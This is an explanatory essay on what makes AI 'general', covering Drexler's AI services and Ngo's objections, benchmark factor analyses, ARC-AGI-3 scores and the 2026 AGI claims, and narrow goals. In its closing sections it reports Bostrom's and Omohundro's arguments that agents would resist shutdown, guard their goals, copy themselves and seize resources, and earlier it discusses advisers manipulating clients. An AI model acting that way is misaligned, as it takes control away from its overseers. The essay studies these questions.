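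GPT-2's results on reading comprehension are better evidence of transfer to new tasks. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100. This matched or beat three of the four comparison systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 examples. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage when that word can be predicted only from the wider context, it raised language models' accuracy from 19% to 53%, or 63% with a filter that excluded very common words. It was much weaker at other tasks, answering only about 4% of a set of factual questions correctly and translating from French far worse than specialised systems.

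GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights. OpenAI's researchers tested it by including a few worked examples in its input, without changing its weights.

| | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, a few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (score out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 | 85 |
| LAMBADA (accuracy) | 63% | 76% | 86% |

The last column combines transfer with a little learning during use. A few examples could not have taught a network to read, so nearly all of the ability must have come from earlier training.

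It is harder to tell whether GPT-3 was applying something general or recalling similar text. When shown examples, it got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions and only about 10% of five-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of the answers. But if it had fully learned how to add, it would not have failed so often on longer numbers.

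Yudkowsky had described GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. In their written exchange *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo replied that there is a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them more abstractly. The arithmetic results fit his view fairly well, since GPT-3 had learned more than a list of sums, but not a reliable method.

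### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a way to get general AI without a single general system, which he called *comprehensive AI services*. A service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It may need very broad knowledge to translate well, but its task is limited in scope, time and computing power.

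In Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, one of the services would be developing new services. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and points out that a system can build a new capability without changing itself. He says "comprehensive" in effect means the same as "general" in AGI.

His model depends on separating learning from competence. He writes that we call children intelligent because they can learn, and experts intelligent because of what they can already do. People normally learn and perform with the same brain, but developers can pool the experience of thousands of copies of a program, train a new version elsewhere and use it to update every copy.

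Drexler explains how narrow services could cover a wide range of work by imagining a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the space, and broader services are larger tiles. Software could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and send each request to the nearest suitable service, much as online shops match customers with products. If no existing service covered a request, a slower service would train a new specialist to handle it. If that failed, still broader research services that use more resources would look for a new design.

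Such a collection can transfer knowledge between its parts. Drexler gives the example of a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds but rare on roads. A driving system trained only on roads might handle it badly, but could draw on another service's knowledge of how people behave. He regards the use of one specialist in many contexts as a powerful form of transfer learning.

Drexler would also divide up the chief executive's job. He expects AI to take over decisions that must be made very quickly, such as trades in financial markets. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. On this view, nobody needs to train an AI chief executive, because services can do the analysis and drafting while a person keeps the authority.

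### Ngo's objections

Ngo (2019) agreed with part of this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, which appeared that January, before GPT-2 came out. He thought AI services might well replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system could learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding the law as they do. But he saw a dilemma for the model as a whole, because powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weaker ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified system.

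He doubted that all complex work divides neatly into services. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he wrote and draw on wide background knowledge. He was unsure how separate services for understanding ideas, writing essays and researching AI safety could share that work. He accepted that a system could have parts, but objected to requiring that people specify the parts and their connections, or even understand them, because systems that learned their own internal organisation were already outperforming ones people had designed.

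Ngo also argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed the same faculties, it would probably be more efficient to combine those services in one system, especially if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do and so avoid constant retraining. Drexler can reply that many services could share a component, such as one for understanding language, and that his model includes services for training new specialists.

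His reply is less convincing about speed. A person given an unfamiliar assignment at work can often start within minutes, while a collection of specialised systems that has to gather data and train a new specialist might need days. If the data are too scarce, as Ngo thinks they are for running a company, the collection might never produce a competent specialist. Transfer therefore matters most for tasks that are urgent or rare.

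Ngo expected competition to make the human chief executive redundant. Once a person could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carried it out, the company would gain nothing by employing a human in that role. The services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because giving it up would increase the risks while bringing fewer and fewer benefits. These predictions are mainly about what owners and executives will choose. A company with an AI capable of running it could still employ a person to make the final decisions.

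### Can a collection be general when no part of it is?

If being general means doing a set list of tasks, a collection of narrow systems is general when together they do enough of those tasks, even without sharing a network. Similarly, a hospital treats a far wider range of illnesses than any of its doctors could alone.

A collection can also do tasks that none of its members can do alone. If one service translates Japanese and another checks chemical reactions for hazards, together they can check a Japanese laboratory manual. With 100 services there are 9,900 ways to run one after a different one, but most would be useless, and the difficulty is in finding the useful ones. For familiar requests, matching each one to the nearest service may be enough. But someone who asks how to keep a small town's hospital open needs a system that can work out which services would help, in what order to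 use them, and whether their answers make sense together.

Ngo expected such coordination to need a broad understanding of the world. If he is right, a collection that copes with unexpected requests has a general part, the coordinator. Drexler could divide the coordinator into narrower services too, and together they could still be general, just as a person's brain is general although no single neuron is. Ngo similarly remarked that, if a "service" need not do a specific known task, each lobe of the brain would count as one. Whether a collection is general depends on whether its parts, organised as they are, can handle new tasks.

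It also matters who adds a missing service. The table compares three collections, assuming that each already covers the tasks on some agreed list.

| | Repertoire reading | Learnability reading | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can add services** | General | Not general | Only by combining existing services in new ways |
| **Engineers build each new service** | General | General only together with the engineers | Depends on how much the engineers reuse |
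| **The collection builds new services on request** | General | General, for the tasks it can learn within its budget | Yes, if new services reuse what others have learned |

In the last case, a person still has to commission each new service, but the collection is no less general if the person only has to say what they want. An architect who waits for clients can still design many kinds of building. In Drexler's account, services would interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test the product, and improve it after release. He did not claim that AI could already do all this. In 2019 people still had to define the range of designs for an automated search to explore, and he expected major innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

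A collection of specialised systems is less general by itself if people have to do more than request a new task. If engineers have to collect the data, choose the design and work out why the first version failed, they are doing part of the learning. The same is true if a person has to notice that a service is missing. Suppose a collection is planning a bridge and needs a forecast of river flooding that none of its services can make. If it identifies the gap and asks a person for permission to build a forecaster, that person controls whether it uses an ability it already has. If it carries on without the forecast until an engineer spots the problem, it lacks an ability it would need to direct its own learning.

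### Foundation models and today's agents

Drexler wrote his report between 2016 and 2018, when training a separate model for each task was still common. Developers have since relied more on *foundation models*, which they train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks through fine-tuning or written instructions. Critics of the services model now usually say that it overlooked how much a single system could learn.

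Much of the case for foundation models is economic. If training a specialist from scratch costs c, and training a foundation model costs F plus a for each adaptation, the foundation model is cheaper for n tasks when

F + na < nc, or n > F / (c − a)

With made-up costs of $10 million for each specialist system, $1 billion for a foundation model and $100,000 for each adaptation of it, the foundation model is cheaper for anyone who needs more than 101 tasks done. This calculation leaves out running costs, which can favour specialists. A small translation program may translate well enough and be much cheaper to run than a model that can also write software.

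The criticism is partly unfair to Drexler. He discussed fine-tuning existing networks for similar tasks, and thought translation systems would benefit from learning about philosophy, history and chemistry. But he doubted that training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would have a compelling advantage, and found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. This doubt now looks mistaken, at least for tasks done in language. It looks more justified for his example of a system that combined witty conversation with skilful driving, since companies have generally developed chatbots and self-driving cars separately.

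AI agents in 2025 and 2026 have combined the two approaches. Google's "AI co-scientist", announced in February 2025, takes a scientist's research goal in ordinary language and uses separate agents to propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and improve the best. The agents can also search the web and use specialised AI models. This division of labour looks much like Drexler's, but all the agents ran on Gemini 2.0, so most of the specialised parts were the same general model with different instructions. GPT-5 similarly used a router to choose between a faster model and one that reasoned for longer, and both could handle a wide range of subjects.

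A combination can also outperform one of its members, as when Mistral Large did better using the memory that Sonnet had built. Drexler was right that useful AI systems would divide work and call on specialised tools. Ngo expected coordination to need broad understanding, which also fits these systems, because a general model usually chooses the tools and interprets the results. The systems provide little evidence that a collection of only narrow parts can handle unfamiliar work, since few of them have been built that way.

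### What each side infers for safety

Drexler concludes that people can get the benefits of general AI without building a powerful agent that pursues open-ended goals. A translation service gains nothing by acquiring more computers or preventing its own replacement, because either would waste resources it could use for translating. Developers can also test a fixed product before release and have other services look for its faults. People can set the aims of research and monitor its results without taking part in every step, so he thinks oversight need not slow progress much.

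Drexler proposes a similar safeguard for AI advisers: developers should score them on what a plan would be worth if the client followed it, rather than on actual results. Suppose plan X would be worth 10 if followed, but the client has only a 50% chance of accepting it, while plan Y would be worth 6 and the client would certainly accept it. An adviser trained to maximise actual results would recommend Y, because its expected value is 6 and X's is only 5, or exaggerate the merits of X to make the client accept it. An adviser scored on what a plan would be worth if followed would recommend X and gain nothing by manipulating the client. Drexler warns that competition between developers may still favour appealing but harmful advice.

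He also warns that services could help criminals, make products more addictive, or interact in ways that unexpectedly resemble a single agent. They would also make it easier to build the kind of AGI he considers unnecessary, and he expects someone to build one unless others prevent it.

Ngo agreed that a superintelligent collection of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. But he thought technical safety researchers should concentrate on unified agents, because someone would eventually build them and they would overtake the services. Another reason was that a larger risk is usually easier to reduce by a given amount. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers it by 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths lowers it by only 4.5. He accepted that his conclusion could change if the risks from services were much easier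 to reduce, and he was less confident of this argument than of his others.

Transfer makes testing harder whether developers build a single system or a collection. If a system's main strength is doing tasks that nobody trained it for, its developers can't check its behaviour on all of them in advance. They have to rely on its good behaviour, as well as its skill, carrying over to new situations.

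Foundation models also weaken one of Drexler's safeguards. If three independent services each miss 10% of faults, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. But if they run on the same foundation model and tend to miss the same faults, all three could miss as many as one in ten. On the other hand, few companies can afford to train the most capable foundation models, so regulators and outside testers have fewer developers to inspect.

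## How the definitions judge the same AI systems

An AI system can do many tasks and still be slow to learn new ones, or learn quickly without transferring much of what it learns to other tasks. If the systems that can do the most tasks were usually also the fastest learners, people who disagreed about what "general" means would still mostly agree about which systems are general.

### What correlated scores would mean

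Suppose fifty AI systems take a test of arithmetic and a test of translation. The correlation between the tests, a number from −1 to 1, is positive if systems that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests nearly all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. He attributed it to a single *general factor*. Researchers estimate this factor by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people. It typically captures 40% to 60% of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

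If AI scores were correlated in the same way, the choice of task list would matter less. A system near the top of one list would usually be near the top of another, so we could often rank systems without settling which list is right. But the ranking wouldn't show how much any of them can do. If every system scored 30 points lower on every test, the correlations and the ranking would be the same.

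Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, examined whether these correlations are stronger among better AI systems. Spearman had found them weaker among more able people. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a group with normal ability, perhaps because hard problems require a combination of special skills. If this "law of diminishing returns" held for AI, the general factor would explain less as systems improved. Hernández-Orallo looked for it among programs entered in a 2015 competition to play many video games, and among very simple programs acting in artificial worlds. It didn't appear in either, though the data didn't clearly support the reverse.

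A general factor describes a group of test-takers, so it can't tell us how general any one of them is. Adding a thousand copies of a chess program to the group would change the factor without changing any of the systems. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore proposed measures that apply to a single system. If ψ(h) is again the success rate at difficulty h, then

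capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

generality Γ = 1/S

For example, suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. Both have a capability of 5. The first has M = 12.5 and a spread of 0, so its generality is infinite. The second has M = 25 and a spread of 5, so its generality is 0.2. Unlike Dhar and colleagues' formula for Γ, this one does not penalize a system for solving harder tasks, because any system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a spread of 0, whatever that difficulty is.

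Under this definition, a system is general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is very low. An assistant that could do every simple task and no harder ones would be perfectly general.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, rats, apes and AI systems in 13 comparisons. In nine of them, the correlation between capability and generality was between −0.2 and 0.2, so capability barely predicted generality. In one comparison, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns solved some hard series but missed easy ones of other kinds, and were less general than most of the people despite their high capability. All the comparisons measured what the systems could already do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the same measures could apply to learning, but left that for later work.

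### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers have since applied Spearman's method to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard test, as a mental test. Ilić and Gignac did this in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Later analyses include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and 10 benchmarks. All four found a general factor. The table shows how much of the variation in scores it accounted for in the first three.

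| | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

An earlier analysis of 29 models instead found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest factor, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size.

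Part of the general factor comes from progress over time, because newer models in a sample will be better than older ones at nearly everything, which makes every pair of benchmarks correlate. Krakauer's 90% fell to 77% when he removed the effect of release date. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, which are median correlations of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

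Krakauer also suggests that models are becoming more specialised. When he analysed separate periods using four benchmarks, the factor captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after that. But the last figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm the change.

The reason one factor captures so much is less clear. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Suppose a company spends $1 million training a model to write software and $1 million training it to write poetry, then doubles both sums every year. The model's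 scores in software and poetry will rise together even if training in one doesn't improve the other.

The two worlds differ in how much transfer there is, so we can't tell from a strong general factor whether models resemble system E, which needed training on all 100 of its tasks, or system F, which needed training on only 20. Chollet makes a related point about people, whose scores on different tests of physical fitness would also correlate even though fitness has no single cause.

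Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a smaller second factor. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on software and computer use, and the benefits apparently didn't extend to everything else.

A strong general factor also doesn't rule out surprising failures. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test in which the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen a box needlessly. On an easy version that used only images, people averaged 0.96 out of 1, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 and its scores varied widely over three identical runs. In another version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text, although the text only repeated information already in the image.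 Both models are from 2025, and later ones may not have the same weaknesses.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, tests learning more directly. It consists of small computer games that come with no instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing video games and the other games in the test.

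The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%, though testers stop it after five times as many. Later levels count for more. A score of 63% need not mean that the AI failed a third of the levels, because it would also get about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline.

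The baseline is roughly the median for people who completed the level. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The designers dropped games that didn't meet this standard.

When the foundation released the test, the best models scored under 1%. The later scores below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

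| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

A *harness* is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI developer features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, but it repeatedly lost track of its earlier reasoning in the standard one.

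Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, while its best score in the standard harness was 62.7%. On games it solved in both, the adapter runs were more than three times as fast.

The standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for every company's model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, though only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. The adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize's results list GPT-6 at 99.95%, which suggests that the list includes runs with adapters, so the autumn scores may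 not be comparable with the earlier ones.

In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games, but acknowledged that Astra had reached human parity by this measure.

Even so, ARC Prize said that Astra's result did not prove it was AGI, and had said at the launch that a perfect score would not. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, and most take a person only a few minutes. Success at them is poor evidence that a system could learn to run a hospital, where goals conflict and the results of a decision may take years to appear.

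The score counts actions, so it also leaves out how much money a run costs. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The price of using AI may fall.

The score also doesn't account for what a model learned before the test. With the earlier ARC puzzles, the foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the numbering wasn't in the prompt. The foundation took this as a sign that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. ARC-AGI-3's private games are designed to differ from its public ones, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of imitations. The model might then be good at learning this kind of game without being unusually good at learning anything else.

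Something like this may explain why models that do well on the older puzzles often fail at the games. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on the first set of ARC puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.6% on the games. It had closed most of the gap with GPT-6 on the puzzles but almost none on the games.

### Had AGI arrived in September 2026?

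OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this as about when AGI was created, perhaps with Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler noted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had already said so earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, TechSpot reported.

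The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra's results with many tests researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test. Some of the abilities had not been directly tested in Astra, and the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

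The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. Together, the two models showed a wider range of abilities than Astra had alone, so the result is better evidence that OpenAI's systems are general as a group than that Astra is general by itself.

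The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Huang's statement an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). He pointed to ten varied tasks he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, where success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. By his count, Astra could do only one or two. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he also argued that good benchmark results don't show that a system has the general abilities people expect of human-like intelligence.

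The table applies the different readings to Astra as it was in September. The percentages for work tasks are from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

| Standard | Evidence | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Repertoire:** outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on office tasks, 41.4% on automating workflows | Not shown |
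| **Repertoire:** has the abilities of a well-educated adult (*A Definition of AGI*) | GPT-5, an older model, scored 57%, and the standard is 100% | Unclear |
| **Repertoire:** does eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's count | No |
| **Learnability:** learns unfamiliar tasks in use, as efficiently as a person | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, 62.7% without | Yes, for short games with fixed rules |
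| **Learnability:** needs no more total experience than a person | Models like Astra learn from far more text than anyone could read | No |
| **Learnability:** can learn every possible task | No finite system can | No |
| **Transfer:** succeeds at new kinds of task without training on them | The private games are unlike the public ones, but Astra's training may have included similar games | Probably, to some extent |
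| **Learning that lasts:** keeps new skills for later use | ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test what a model retains after a game ends | Not shown |

The definitions lead to different judgments even of a single system. The strongest evidence that Astra is general comes from its ability to learn new games. The evidence is much weaker under OpenAI's definition, although Brockman is the company's president. A system that outperformed people at most paid work would presumably automate more than 41% of the workflows in a test, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's definition exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

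Some of the objections are not really about breadth. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of Marcus's ten tasks require something closer to superintelligence. If so, a system could fail them because it wasn't skilled enough and still do a very wide range of easier work. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would refute only the claim that Astra matches every human ability.

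Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and only did things for him that he could have done himself, though it did them faster. This criticizes the quality of its work. A system that could do everything Goertzel can do would be general by most standards based on human abilities, even if it was unoriginal. But if originality is one of those abilities, lacking it is also a gap in what Astra can do.

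Bach expects a truly intelligent system to read far less than people do and learn much better from it. He also complains about how much computing power today's models use for even simple queries. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly counter his objection about learning, because Astra learned a new game from less experience of it than most people needed. But he can reply that Astra's earlier training should count as experience too.

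Agüera y Arcas's standard is much easier to meet. He thinks that learning to predict language requires so much knowledge of the world that it makes an unlimited range of other tasks possible, and that AGI therefore arrived with the early language models. By that standard, Huang was right that AGI had arrived, but it had done so several years before he announced it.

Brockman's and Huang's claims are therefore true under some definitions, false under others, and unproven under OpenAI's own. Since neither man said which definition he meant, no test result could have shown the claims to be wrong.

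### What a test can miss

The difference between what a system can do and what it could learn to do also matters for safety. Before releasing a model, testers may check whether it can break into a protected computer or help someone make a weapon. If the model fails, they learn something about what it can do now, but not what it could do after someone spends a few thousand dollars on further training or writes a better harness.

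Let q(t) again be a model's current score on task t, and let q_B(t) be the best score anyone could get from it with a budget B for training, tools and engineering. The gap is q_B(t) − q(t). Testers can never measure q_B(t) exactly because they can't try every possible improvement. They can only show that it is at least as high as the best score they have achieved.

The ARC Prize Foundation measured part of this gap in 2026 without training the model. It hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write programs to search and reorganise the record of its past moves. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

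Opus 4.6 originally scored zero on both TR87 and BP35, so a tester could not have predicted from those scores that the same harness would let it master TR87 but make no difference on BP35. The second zero on BP35, with the harness, isn't conclusive either, since a different harness might have worked. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia later enabled Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, to clear every level of ARC-AGI-3.

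These gains came from better software around an unchanged model, so they don't show how much cheap training would add. Results on the older ARC puzzles suggest it can add a lot. The team that won the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second set with a model of only 4 billion weights, less than a fortieth the size of GPT-3. They trained it on artificially generated puzzles before the test and again during it. The ARC Prize Foundation discounts such methods when it measures general intelligence, because it wants to know how a model handles a problem nobody prepared it for.

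Safety testers, by contrast, need to know what a model can do after thorough preparation. Someone who wants to use it for a cyberattack will do as much of this preparation as their resources allow, and if its developer has published the weights, nobody can stop them from training it further. Testers should therefore try to improve a model's performance on dangerous tasks before reporting that it can't do them, and publish how much time, money and training they used. A failure after a serious attempt is much more reassuring than a failure on the first try, but only with regard to attackers who have similar resources.

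## General subgoals under one narrow main goal

An AI system whose only main goal is to make paperclips might have to buy steel, design machines, negotiate with suppliers and defend itself in court. Because this work is broad, some people conclude that a system with one narrow main goal can still be general in its subgoals. This is true of only some narrow goals, partly because "narrow" has several meanings.

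### Three meanings of "narrow"

A goal may be narrow because it is *simple to state*, like "make as many paperclips as possible". It may belong to a *closed domain*, such as chess, where fixed rules determine the available actions and what counts as success. Or it may be *small*, requiring only a small change in the world, such as putting one cup of coffee on a desk.

| Goal | Simple to state | Closed domain | Small |
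|---|---|---|---|
| Win this game of chess by making legal moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a school timetable that obeys 5,000 listed rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch a cup of coffee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Yes | No | No |
| Give everyone in a country a good life by their own standards | No | No | No |

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue from GC.0 (no goal) to GC.5. A GC.1 agent pursues one goal fairly directly, while a GC.2 agent pursues one that takes a more complicated sequence of actions. A GC.3 agent breaks a complex goal into subgoals. A GC.4 agent must balance and order many subgoals, some of them difficult in themselves. A GC.5 agent can also interpret vague objectives and generate its own goals without limit.

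They suggest several ways to measure a goal's complexity, including the length of its shortest description and the number of steps needed to achieve it. These measures can give opposite answers. The paperclip goal takes only a few words to describe, but a plan for making as many as possible could have millions of steps.

### The argument step by step

The argument that a narrow goal can require general ability has two premises and a conclusion.

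1. Some goals that are simple to state can be reached only by achieving subgoals in many different domains.
2. For some of these goals, nobody can list all the necessary subgoals in advance, because they depend on circumstances that nobody can fully predict.
3. A system that reliably reaches such a goal without help must therefore be able to form new subgoals, and achieve them, in many domains.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) supports the first premise with the example of an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To score highly, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry stone to shape into new pebbles, or build a company that collects them.

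The pebble goal has no end point, so "reaching" it has to mean scoring above some threshold. An agent could collect ten pebbles a day with a beach and a mechanical arm, but collecting a billion a day would take an industry. The first premise is therefore false for low thresholds and plausible for high ones.

The second premise is strongest for long projects that involve other people, because programmers could give the agent a tide table but could not anticipate every objection a landowner might raise.

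The conclusion applies only to systems that succeed at their main goal. If a system had the main goal of making paperclips but was hopeless at it, we could infer nothing about its abilities. The conclusion also covers only the abilities that the goal requires. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that these depend on the agent's situation as well as its goal. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own.

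### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any main goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Since this skill can serve any goal, he thinks a superintelligent system could care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

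Bostrom answers the objection that a truly intelligent system would realise paperclips are not worth devoting itself to. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a strong enough conflicting desire could override them. If full rationality includes grasping moral facts, a system might lack that part of rationality and still plan extremely well.

The orthogonality thesis supports only one part of the argument for general subgoals, that a narrow main goal and general ability are compatible. It does not imply that a narrow goal would *produce* general ability, and it allows for very stupid paperclip makers as well as very intelligent ones.

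Bostrom's other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that some subgoals would help an agent achieve a wide range of main goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: surviving, keeping one's main goals unchanged, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro had already described similar tendencies in *The basic AI drives* (2008).

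According to this thesis, many different goals lead to the same few subgoals. The argument for generality depends on almost the reverse claim, that one goal leads to many different subgoals. The two claims are still connected, because an agent might acquire resources by trading, mining, borrowing or stealing, each of which takes different skills. But an agent that could get everything it needed by trading shares would need only a narrow ability to achieve this convergent subgoal.

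Philosophers have recently questioned how much instrumental convergence can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but points out that we can't always tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version strong enough to show that AI would try to disempower humanity.

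These criticisms mostly don't affect the argument for generality, which depends on what a goal requires, not on whether agents tend to seek power. A paperclip-making AI that obeyed every law and never tried to control anyone would still have to deal with engineers, suppliers and tax inspectors.

### Chess, paperclips, shares and reproduction

Omohundro wrote that, without special precautions, a robot that plays chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would resist being turned off because it could not play chess while off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would resist attempts to make it value draughts as well as chess, because it would then play less chess.

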